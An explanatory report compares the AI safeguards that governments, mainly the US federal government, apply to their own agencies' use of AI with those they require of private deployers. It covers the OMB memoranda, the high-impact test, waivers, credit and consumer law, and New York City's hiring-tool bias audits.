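# How the AI safeguards governments set for themselves compare with those they set for private companies

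## What is being compared, and how

Governments both regulate and use artificial intelligence (AI). Tax offices, benefit agencies, police forces and border services use software to sort applications, flag suspected fraud or match faces, and banks, insurers and employers use software for much the same tasks. A government can therefore write internal rules for its own departments and agencies, and private-sector rules for companies and other non-state bodies. These rules often differ even when the software is similar. Several governments require their own departments to list, test and supervise the AI they use, but require less of companies with similar systems. In policing and defence, and in many countries in ordinary public services too, governments require less of themselves than of companies.

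A fair comparison needs organisations in the same position. A developer builds an AI system, while a deployer uses one in its own work. If a city council and a supermarket chain buy the same tool for screening job applicants, both are deployers, and the software firm that sold it is the developer. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains why the two can see risk differently. A developer often does not know how buyers will use its system, and a deployer may not notice that its use carries risks the developer did not consider. Governments' internal rules fall mostly on deployers, so the natural comparison is with rules for private deployers rather than, say, a safety law for the handful of companies that train the largest models.

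Rules for deployers draw on a fairly small set of safeguards. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to pick out claims for a fraud check. For a use case inventory, the agency publishes a list of the AI systems it uses or plans to use, including this one. For an impact assessment, its staff write down what the model is for, what data it uses, what benefits they expect and whom it could harm. Testing before use means running the model on realistic claims, ideally ones whose outcome the agency already knows, before it affects anybody's payments. Monitoring continues those checks once the model is in use, because claimants and fraud patterns change, which can make the model less accurate.

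Human review is a check by a person who can change or reject what the model produces, before or after it takes effect. An official who can only pass the result along does not count. Notice means telling claimants that software played a part in a decision, and appeal means giving them a way to contest that decision. A right to appeal is of little use without notice, since few people will challenge a system they don't know about.

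### Instructions, contracts and statutes

A government can impose any of these safeguards through an instruction to its own staff, a term in a contract or a statute. The choice determines whose agreement the government needs and how long the safeguard takes to put in place.

The executive can issue an instruction quickly and without anyone else's agreement. On 23 January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies run, to revise its memorandum on agencies' use of AI. OMB issued the replacement seventy days later, on 3 April (Friedler and Selbst, 2025, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*). The weakness of an instruction is that the next administration can replace it whenever it wants. The memorandum OMB replaced was barely a year old.

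An instruction to agencies also applies only within government. On 29 September 2026 a presidential order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", where they had written "artificial intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but leaves the statutory definition of AI in place and doesn't require anyone to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Only Congress can change the statutes, so the president's science adviser was given sixty days to propose wording for legislation.

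Contract terms bind only companies that choose to sell to the state. US agencies must write OMB's safeguards into their contracts for AI systems with serious effects on people, so a firm that sells such a system to an agency takes on duties that no general law imposes. Those duties cover only that contract, and the firm can usually sell the same software to a private buyer without them.

A statute binds companies whether or not they agree, but a legislature has to pass it, which gives companies time to lobby against it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first duties applied from February 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight jurisdictions, records that a further regulation in 2026 changed the timetable for several obligations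 on high-risk systems.

Governments also combine these forms. Congress wrote the federal use case inventory into law in 2022, so a new president can rewrite the accompanying memorandum but cannot abolish the inventory by order. Still, some of the gap between internal and private-sector rules may exist simply because a government can instruct its own staff in weeks but needs years to legislate for everyone else.

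### Five questions for every case

A long, sternly worded document can have less effect than a short one. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a statute can create a duty but leave later rules to specify how it works, and that voluntary guidance can describe good practice in more detail than any law but carry no penalty. Rules this different can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

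1. Whom does the rule cover? The answer depends partly on how the rule defines AI. The US federal memoranda take in even simple statistical models such as logistic regression, which a narrower definition would miss.
2. What does it require? "Must" and "should" differ, and so does "where appropriate". Under the same memoranda, agencies have to test a system with serious effects before they use it, but they consult the public about it only where they judge that appropriate.
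3. Who checks? It may be the deployer itself, a central office, an outside regulator, a court, or members of the public who read a register.
4. What happens on a breach? The deployer may face a fine or a lawsuit, or have to switch the system off. Sometimes nothing happens.
5. What is exempt? Common exemptions cover national security, research and small firms. Some rules also let an official excuse a particular system.

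Two American cases show why the wording of a duty is a poor guide to how strictly it is overseen. Federal agencies must stop using a system that has serious effects on rights or safety if they do not apply the required safeguards. But each agency's own chief AI officer oversees compliance and can grant waivers. Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB could not realistically monitor the thousands of systems in use, and it leaves much of the judgement to the agencies. For national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2026), the federal regulator that supervises them, has issued a framework covering risk classification, human control, testing and monitoring, but it calls the controls "illustrative". The framework is written for bank examiners, who inspect banks from outside, so banks must answer to an outsider even though their rule is softer than the agencies'.

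For the *AI Risk Management Framework*, the best-known American guide on AI risk, the answer to most of the same five questions is "nobody" or "nothing". NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, after eighteen months of work with more than 240 organisations, and is now revising it. It is voluntary and open to any organisation. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad the consequences would be, and offers a process for identifying, measuring and reducing that risk.

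NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry guideline sets a limit, organisations should define a reasonable one for themselves. Two lenders could find the same error rate in the same credit model, make opposite decisions about whether to keep it, and both say they had followed the framework. NIST does advise organisations to stop using a system whose risks are unacceptable, and gives examples such as severe harm already under way, but in less extreme cases the organisation decides what is acceptable. Friedler and Selbst conclude that an organisation with a high tolerance for risk can implement the framework while doing little or nothing to manage risk. They contrast this with the federal memoranda, in which OMB names the effects that agencies have to guard against. The federal government thus tells its own agencies which risks matter but lets companies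 decide for themselves.

### A gap that runs in both directions

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions and found that the opposite of the US pattern is more common. Researchers in each country used public documents to answer questionnaires covering November 2023 to September 2025, and a separate team reviewed their answers. Thirty-seven of the index's 38 indicators fall under five equally weighted headings, one of which is AI use in public service. Under each heading, government policy counts for 60% of the score, wider conditions such as the rule of law for 30%, and the work of civil society groups for 10%. The remaining indicator records government uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy, such as mass facial recognition, and takes between 4% and 10% off a country's final score. The average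 country scored about 35 out of 100.

Public service was the weakest of the five headings. For each policy topic, the researchers looked for what they call a framework, meaning any law, policy, strategy or guideline, binding or not. They found one in 42% of cases overall, but in only 31% on public-sector AI. Some 26% of countries had a framework for fair and accountable procurement of AI, which covers government purchasing and the terms suppliers must accept. Only 18% had one requiring the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, the lowest figure in the index, while 58% had one on transparency in AI generally. The researchers also found credible evidence of unacceptable-risk uses by governments in 35 countries. Adams and colleagues conclude that governments set expectations for the wider AI market more readily than they accept equivalent scrutiny of their own use.

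That conclusion is probably right, but the headline figures are a rough measure of it. The index does not match duties on companies with the same duties on the state. Its three public-service topics are training for civil servants, disclosure and procurement. It counts general laws on impact assessments or human oversight under other headings, even though they may bind agencies as well as companies. For example, the researchers credited EU-wide laws to member states under ten topics, none of them in public service, although the AI Act also applies to public authorities. This raises the 42% figure but not the 31% figure.

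Including civil-service training in the public-service average also distorts the comparison in the other direction. The three public-service topics average 31%, with disclosure at 18% and procurement at 26%, so about half of all countries must have a framework for training civil servants. Training is useful, but it does not restrain the state in the way that a published register does. Without it, the average drops to 22%. The most informative figure is the 18% of countries with a disclosure rule, because there the researchers asked directly about the state's own conduct.

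In some countries, the gap runs in the opposite direction from the global average. Canada scored 71 for AI in public service, its best result under any heading, and 53 for trust and safety, which covers areas such as security, redress and impact assessments. Yet Canada is still among the 35 countries with evidence of unacceptable-risk use, along with Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Adams and colleagues concede that open countries may appear on that list partly because misuse is easier to discover there, and that a government engaged in serious violations can still score fairly well.

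China's scores are nearly the reverse of Canada's, with its highest (64) for trust and safety and its lowest (31) for public service. Companies that offer AI services to the public in China have binding duties. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI, for example, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public, such as an office that uses a model for internal paperwork. Government bodies have separate guidance for their own use. The 33-point gap between the two scores can't be attributed to the rules alone, because the public-service score also reflects public access to information and civil society's ability to hold the government to account.

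## US federal agencies and the companies they could be compared with

OMB's rules on AI bind federal agencies, and no federal law puts the same set of duties on companies. But companies must follow older laws on credit and consumer protection, which in some situations protect people better than the agencies' own rules.

### From an executive order to two memoranda

The agencies' rules began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, in the last weeks of his first term. It set nine principles for agencies' use of AI, including accuracy, security and regular monitoring, and required agencies to compile use case inventories. In the same month Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which told OMB to write guidance for agencies. Two years later OMB had not done so, and Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act, adding that the guidance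 should draw on the order's principles. Neither Biden nor Trump has revoked the order, and Friedler and Selbst credit the second act with helping it last.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that agencies could not write the compliance plans the law required because OMB had still published nothing for them to comply with. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations and the other sixteen had not carried out theirs.

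In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued its guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). It drew heavily on a 2022 White House white paper, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, whose principles included notice, explanation and a human alternative to automated decisions. Those principles applied to companies as well as government, but the white paper had no legal force. Biden could order OMB to make many of its practices binding on agencies, and did so in October 2023. Doing the same for companies would largely have needed new legislation.

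In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which agencies still have to follow.

### Which systems count as high-impact

An agency first has to decide whether M-25-21 covers its software. OMB defines AI broadly but excludes software that only follows rules written by people. M-25-21 therefore applies if a benefits agency trains a model on past claims to find suspicious ones, but not if its software simply flags every claim that shares a bank account with another claim.

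The agency then has to decide whether the system is high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for what the agency decides or does, and the consequences are legally binding, material or otherwise significant in one of six areas:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
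- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

OMB does not define "principal", but it wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision can presumably have more than one. OMB says a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so human review does not automatically take a system out of that category. But OMB also notes that an agency can use AI for part of a sensitive process without the AI's output being a principal basis for the result.

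Suppose a fraud model scores claims from 0 to 100 and investigators open a file only when the score is above 80. The score then largely determines who is investigated. If investigators read every file and treat the score as one clue among many, the agency has a much better argument that the model isn't a principal basis for the decision. Many real systems fall in between, because investigators who read every file may still trust the score more than they realise. Elsewhere in M-25-21, OMB's list of ways AI creates risk includes cases where the AI "merely informs" a decision and cases where the people deciding don't know how far it influenced them, so the strict rules don't cover all the risks OMB describes.

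To make the test easier to apply, OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers, screening job applicants and detecting fraud against government services. But the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can use the same vague test to conclude that the presumption does not apply to its system.

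The list in M-24-10 was worded more broadly. OMB presumed that AI affected rights or safety if agencies used it to "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The definitions already contained the words "principal basis", and an agency could rely on them to remove a system from the strict rules. The 2025 change therefore affected which systems were presumed to be covered more than which systems met the definition. It also made removal easier. Under M-24-10, the agency's chief AI officer had to decide personally, based on a written risk assessment, and report to OMB within thirty days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the reasoning if it asks. The agency must still publish a summary of each decision, and the chief AI officer can reverse it.

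### Seven practices and the ways out of them

An agency has to apply seven minimum practices to each high-impact system.

1. Staff test the system before use, in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world, and plan how to reduce its risks. If the vendor won't share its code or data, they can put queries to the system and examine the answers.
2. Staff write an impact assessment. It covers the system's purpose and benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer from within the agency who did not help to develop the system comments on it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
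3. The agency monitors the system in use, with tests and periodic human review "where feasible", to catch falling performance, security problems and possible breaches of civil rights law.
4. The agency trains the people who operate the system to interpret its output and act on it.
5. The agency provides human oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
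6. People whom an AI-enabled decision affects can get a timely human review and appeal against any harm, "when appropriate". An existing appeals process will do.
7. Users and the public can submit feedback, "where appropriate", and the agency takes it into account.

None of the seven sets a maximum error rate. An official could sign off on a fraud model that wrongly flags one claimant in ten, or one in three, provided the agency had tested it and recorded the result. Friedler and Selbst explain that OMB sets no limit because its rules have to suit both a suicide-risk model and a detector of invasive bullfrogs, and it may lack the expertise to judge either. OMB can check whether an agency completed an assessment much more easily than whether the assessment is correct.

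Agencies can also avoid some or all of the practices. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply the practices and let people opt in or out where possible. This exemption could affect many uses. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that, of the uses whose stage agencies disclosed for 2025, nearly 60% were still in pilot or an earlier phase.

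A waiver excuses a system from one or more practices. To grant one, the chief AI officer must conclude in writing that a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must renew it every year and must report it to OMB within thirty days. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the second ground as more permissive than the Biden-era test, but the two memoranda word it identically. The paper's survey of four agencies' compliance plans shows how little the public knows about waivers. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders said they expected to grant none, while the Department of Homeland Security and the government's main purchasing agency did not disclose whether they had any.

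M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were applying the practices. The memo it replaced, M-24-10, had set a deadline sixteen months earlier, on 1 December 2024, with possible extensions of up to a year. If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. OMB states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so nobody outside government can use it to enforce this duty.

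### What survived the change of administration

Friedler and Selbst put M-24-10 at about 14,700 words and its replacement, M-25-21, at about 9,700. They nevertheless emphasise how much survived, including the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories and the requirement to bring a system into compliance or shut it down. Friedler worked on M-24-10 in the Biden White House, so she has some stake in its legacy, but a comparison of the two texts supports her on these points.

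The largest loss between M-24-10 and M-25-21 is the duty to give notice. Under M-24-10, an agency had to tell people when its use of AI led to a decision against them. OMB's examples were the denial of benefits and "deeming a transaction fraudulent". The notice had to explain how to contact the agency and, where one existed, the right to appeal. Agencies also had to disclose the use of AI to people who used a service that relied on it and were likely to be affected by it. M-25-21 contains neither duty. It still provides for appeals, but these are less useful to a claimant who gets no notice.

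M-25-21 also dropped the right to opt out of AI and use a human alternative. That right had applied only "where practicable", a chief AI officer could waive it, and it did not cover tools used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. The 2025 change therefore removed the notice for people wrongly flagged by a fraud model, but they had never had a right to opt out.

Protection against discrimination also narrowed. Under M-24-10, agencies had to test whether a rights-impacting system worked significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to reduce harmful disparities, even lawful ones. M-25-21 refers instead to effects that may violate the law, and drops the words "equity" and "bias". Friedler and Selbst point out that the president has also declared unconstitutional the legal theory of disparate impact, which holds that a neutral practice can discriminate through its effects. They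 consider that theory much more important for algorithms than the rule against deliberate discrimination. Agencies that adopt the president's view could consider a model lawful even if it wrongly flags one group far more often than another.

Friedler and Selbst are less sure about other cuts, since OMB may have just wanted a shorter document. One cut that may matter more than it first appears is M-24-10's instruction that agencies not use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. M-25-21 still requires agencies to record the expected benefits and potential effects, but instead of requiring the benefits to outweigh the risks, it requires an official to sign to accept the risk.

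Agencies had hardly begun to provide the protections that were lost. The notice duty took effect on 1 December 2024, and OMB withdrew it four months later.

### What agencies reported for 2025

Federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in their 2025 inventories. The count includes pilots, planned systems and some retired ones, but excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Published growth rates for this total differ because they start from different figures for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives an increase of 105% from 1,757 uses. Brookings reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The lower figure is probably an early count from December 2024, before later submissions raised the total. Brookings' rate is the better one, and its implied total agrees with Friedler and Selbst's count of more than two thousand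 uses in the consolidated 2024 inventory.

Even 69% overstates how fast agencies adopted AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, not how much AI it used (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Excluding NASA from both years, growth was about 51%.

Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024 they had classed 351 (16.5%) as affecting rights or safety. The share fell partly because of NASA's research projects and partly because agencies reclassified some uses. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that carried the stricter label in 2024, 175 kept it and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not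 the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the stricter label.

Another 110 uses fell into a presumed high-impact category, but agencies judged that they did not meet the definition. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies also relied on the principal-basis test here, and called it "extremely narrow". Friedler said it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover many trivial uses. Some of the 110 judgements may well be correct, but an agency can escape the rules on the point outsiders find hardest to check. The government's personnel office has since told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the strict rules too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

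The inventory entries for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the safeguard information that OMB required. Agencies may have applied safeguards without recording them, and they began publishing the inventories in January 2026, more than two months before the compliance deadline. But with so much missing, neither the public nor OMB can tell from the inventory which systems comply. Around the deadline, several agencies edited their entries, some to add detail and some to remove the high-impact label.

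### What inspectors found

The Small Business Administration (SBA) and its inspector general, the agency's internal but independent auditor, disagreed about how the principal-basis test applied to a pilot. In January 2026 the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for the pilot, which was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general concluded that the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers said it was not, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency had also left the pilot out of its inventory (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

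The managers may have thought the software only produced leads for human investigators. In its July announcement, the SBA (2026) said the tools would flag anomalies and speed up investigative leads. It also said it had suspended over 150,000 borrowers in five states, which bars them from future small business and disaster loans, but it did not attribute those suspensions to the software. The inspector general still has the better argument, because OMB lists fraud detection by name and a false flag could make someone lose access to loans. The pilot exemption also looks weak, because the SBA described July as the start of a new phase that formalised the pilot.

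The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact AI uses. GAO found that the agency published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, and that officials could not determine why it had not published earlier ones.

In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS, the US tax service, was inconsistent in tracking its checks on data quality in high-impact models (FedScoop, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

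Staff cuts may make human review harder to provide. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He was discussing AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, and wanted to give them minimal privileges and monitor them continuously (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This was one official's opinion about IT work, not a decision to drop human review of benefit claims, and a customs official at the same event wanted to keep humans involved. But human oversight and human review on appeal, the practices in M-25-21 that most help a wrongly flagged person, both take staff time.

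### What federal law requires of a company

Congress has passed no general statute on companies' use of AI. Some states have passed their own laws, which the president sought to curb with an order in December 2025. Otherwise, companies have to follow the laws that already govern each decision, whether a clerk or a model makes it.

Lenders face some of the most detailed rules. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a company must notify a person if it refuses them credit, insurance or a job "in whole or in part" because of information in a consumer report, such as a credit file. It must name the agency that supplied the report and explain the person's right to a free copy and to dispute errors. This duty applies even if the report was only one of several factors, so a lender has no equivalent of the principal-basis argument. The duty depends on where the information came from, not on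 whether AI was used, so a model that runs only on a bank's own records of its dealings with a customer does not trigger it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, and requires them to tell applicants the outcome within thirty days of a completed application. Rejected applicants can also obtain the specific reasons. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. A lender that uses a complex model must therefore be able to work out why the model rejected a particular person.

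Consumer-protection law is broader but less precise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most companies, and financial regulators have similar powers over banks. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters, and of failing to test the system's accuracy before using it. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC was in effect punishing a company for skipping testing that OMB requires agencies to do in advance. But it acted only after years of alleged harm, and no general federal rule had required Rite Aid to publish an inventory or write an impact assessment.

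### One fraud tool at an agency and at a bank

Suppose a federal benefits agency and a national bank buy the same fraud-flagging software. The agency uses it to score benefit claims, and the bank to score loan applications. Both have staff investigate cases with high scores, and both reject a case if the investigator suspects fraud.

The agency has to apply the strict rules if the score is a principal basis for its decisions. Fraud detection is on OMB's list, but the agency could argue, as SBA managers may have done, that its investigators make the real decision. Credit law, by contrast, covers every refusal by the bank, regardless of how much the software contributed.

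The agency must carry out the seven practices and list the tool in its public inventory. The bank must avoid discrimination and give reasons for a refusal. The bank's federal supervisor also has a framework for testing and monitoring AI, but its controls are only illustrative. The agency therefore has to do more before it starts using the tool and tell the public more about it.

M-25-21 does not require the agency to notify the claimant, but other law does. The due process clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond when it takes away a benefit they are entitled to. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing, partly because recipients could already see the reasons and reply in writing. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires an agency to give prompt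 notice when it denies a written application, generally with a brief statement of the grounds.

A 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act gives people stronger protection than anything in M-25-21 when an agency finds suspected fraud by matching its records against another agency's database. In most of these matching programmes, the agency cannot cut or stop a payment until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it.

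None of these laws generally requires the agency to reveal that a model flagged the claim. The agency might tell a claimant that her address did not match another record without mentioning that software had selected her from a million others. The bank can leave the model out of its letter too. M-24-10 would have required the agency to disclose the model's role, so claimants lost that disclosure when the memo was withdrawn, though they are still entitled to notice of the decision itself.

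At the agency, an internal reviewer comments on the impact assessment and the chief AI officer oversees compliance. OMB can ask for the records, and an inspector general or GAO may audit them later. At the bank, government examiners come from outside to check. A court can hear a dispute about either decision, but a claimant challenging the agency would normally be arguing about her benefit, not whether the agency had followed M-25-21.

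An agency that breaches the rules must stop using the tool, but nobody fines it if it carries on. The SBA's inspector general could only make recommendations. A claimant who wins her appeal usually receives the benefit she should have had, but no compensation for the faulty model. Regulators can, by contrast, penalise a bank, and an applicant can sue it for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages if it breaches the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

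The agency can use the pilot exemption or a waiver, and M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. The bank's exemptions depend on what it does with the flag. If it blocks a single credit-card purchase at the till, it generally does not have to give reasons, although it would have to if it rejected a loan application. If it files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, federal law forbids it to tell the customer that the report exists.

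## Hiring: the same tool used by a public and a private employer

Federal agencies and banks can both buy software that reads résumés and ranks applicants. An applicant ranked near the bottom loses the chance of an interview at either employer. Hiring allows a closer comparison than fraud detection because New York City wrote an AI rule specifically for employers in 2021. The federal government's most detailed advice to its own recruiters came almost five years later, and much of it explains when the strict rules do not apply.

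### The personnel office's memo of August 2026

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets hiring policy for federal agencies. On 27 August 2026 its director, Scott Kupor, told department heads that they might be making hiring less efficient, and worse, by not using AI. OMB presumes that hiring and pre-employment screening are high-impact, so Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, explained when agencies can conclude otherwise. He considers four uses generally not high-impact:

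- drafting job announcements and the documents behind them, such as scoring plans and interview questions
- helping officials to evaluate applicants, for example by screening résumés, checking minimum qualifications or summarising candidates
- checking a file for missing documents or procedural errors before a final offer
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate, for example how long it took

Most of this list is easy to accept, but the evaluation of applicants is contentious. A statistical report on last year's hiring does not decide anyone's application. A scoring plan does affect applicants later, but Kupor wants agencies to validate it against the duties of the job first, and to treat the tool that drafted it as high-impact if they don't.

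Like OMB, Kupor accepts that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool. In his view, the test is whether the official's own review or the AI's output justifies the decision. Suppose a job requires three years of bookkeeping, and the software reports that an applicant has two. If an official opens the résumé, finds two years and rejects the applicant for that reason, the résumé justifies the rejection. If she just copies the software's conclusion into the file, the software's output is a principal basis for the decision, even though she signed the form.

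Kupor applies the same reasoning to software that scores or ranks applicants. The strict rules typically don't apply if an official reviews the whole application, can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and then certifies the result. If nobody can trace the score, the tool is probably high-impact, even if an official certifies the result.

These conditions are stricter than the list of exempt uses suggests. The official must be able to reach the same result from the original documents. If 1,000 people apply and each application takes five minutes to read, the reading takes 83 hours, and the software saves little of that time. Agencies buy such tools to save that time, so officials will be tempted to skim. Kupor also tells agencies that use AI to check eligibility to sample enough of its output for accuracy "to support the official's reliance" on it.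 This is in tension with a test that depends on the official's independence from the AI.

OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argued for the memo in a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He blamed incentives, because a personnel officer who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing AI, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

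The point about incentives is plausible, but it supports clearer instructions more than fewer safeguards. Kupor himself reminds agencies that they may use high-impact tools as long as they test them, assess their impact and monitor them. To justify dropping those steps for résumé screening, OPM would need to show that the burden of those steps outweighs their benefit, but Starr gives no figure for how much of the 87 days is spent on reading applications or on compliance. OPM also has an interest in wider adoption, since it is adding AI features to the recruitment systems it runs for other agencies.

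Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties non-profit, told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not count as high-impact. He called the evaluation of applicants the "most striking example", since software can summarise a candidate and recommend a decision without any of the minimum practices applying.

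Anex-Ries's argument is stronger. Kupor's test relies on the reasons an official records, but software can influence her before she has formed any reasons. If she first reads in the software's output that a candidate lacks supervisory experience, she is likely to read the résumé with that gap in mind, and may then cite the résumé in good faith as her reason.

An agency that decides a hiring tool is not high-impact still has duties. An official must document the decision, and OPM supplies a model form for this. The agency must check that the tool correctly applies veterans' preference, the legal advantage that former members of the armed forces get in federal hiring. It must also make the process accessible to disabled applicants, protect their data, keep auditable records and preserve existing ways to challenge a finding of ineligibility. A separate regulation requires the agency's selection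 methods to be job-related. OPM's memo is not binding. It gives the office's views, and each agency makes its own decision.

### New York City's bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The auditor cannot have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Vendors often arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happens.

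The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

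For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large disparity. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1, meaning no disparity. But if the bank interviews only the twenty highest scorers, and sixteen of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

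American enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The groups in the example are tiny (three of twelve Asian women scored above the median), but an employer could publish the same ratio for thousands of applicants and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it would still have to comply with ordinary discrimination law.

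The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before it uses the tool. At least ten business days beforehand, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general statement on its careers page is enough notice. Candidates can ask for an alternative process, but the city's rules explicitly don't require the employer to provide one, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates the provision when it describes it as a right to opt out.

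A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use without a valid audit is a new violation. The law does not define "employer", but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) interprets the law as covering city agencies as well as private firms. The law cannot bind federal agencies, because a city cannot regulate the federal government without the consent of Congress.

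### Few audits and little enforcement

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices, spending up to thirty minutes on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

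The researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found audits from 14 and notices from 12. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such a tool, may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit or notice is lawful.

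The published audits may also overrepresent favorable results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, and in a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a poor result would be rational, because it could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while the maximum fine for one unaudited tool is about $547,500 a year.

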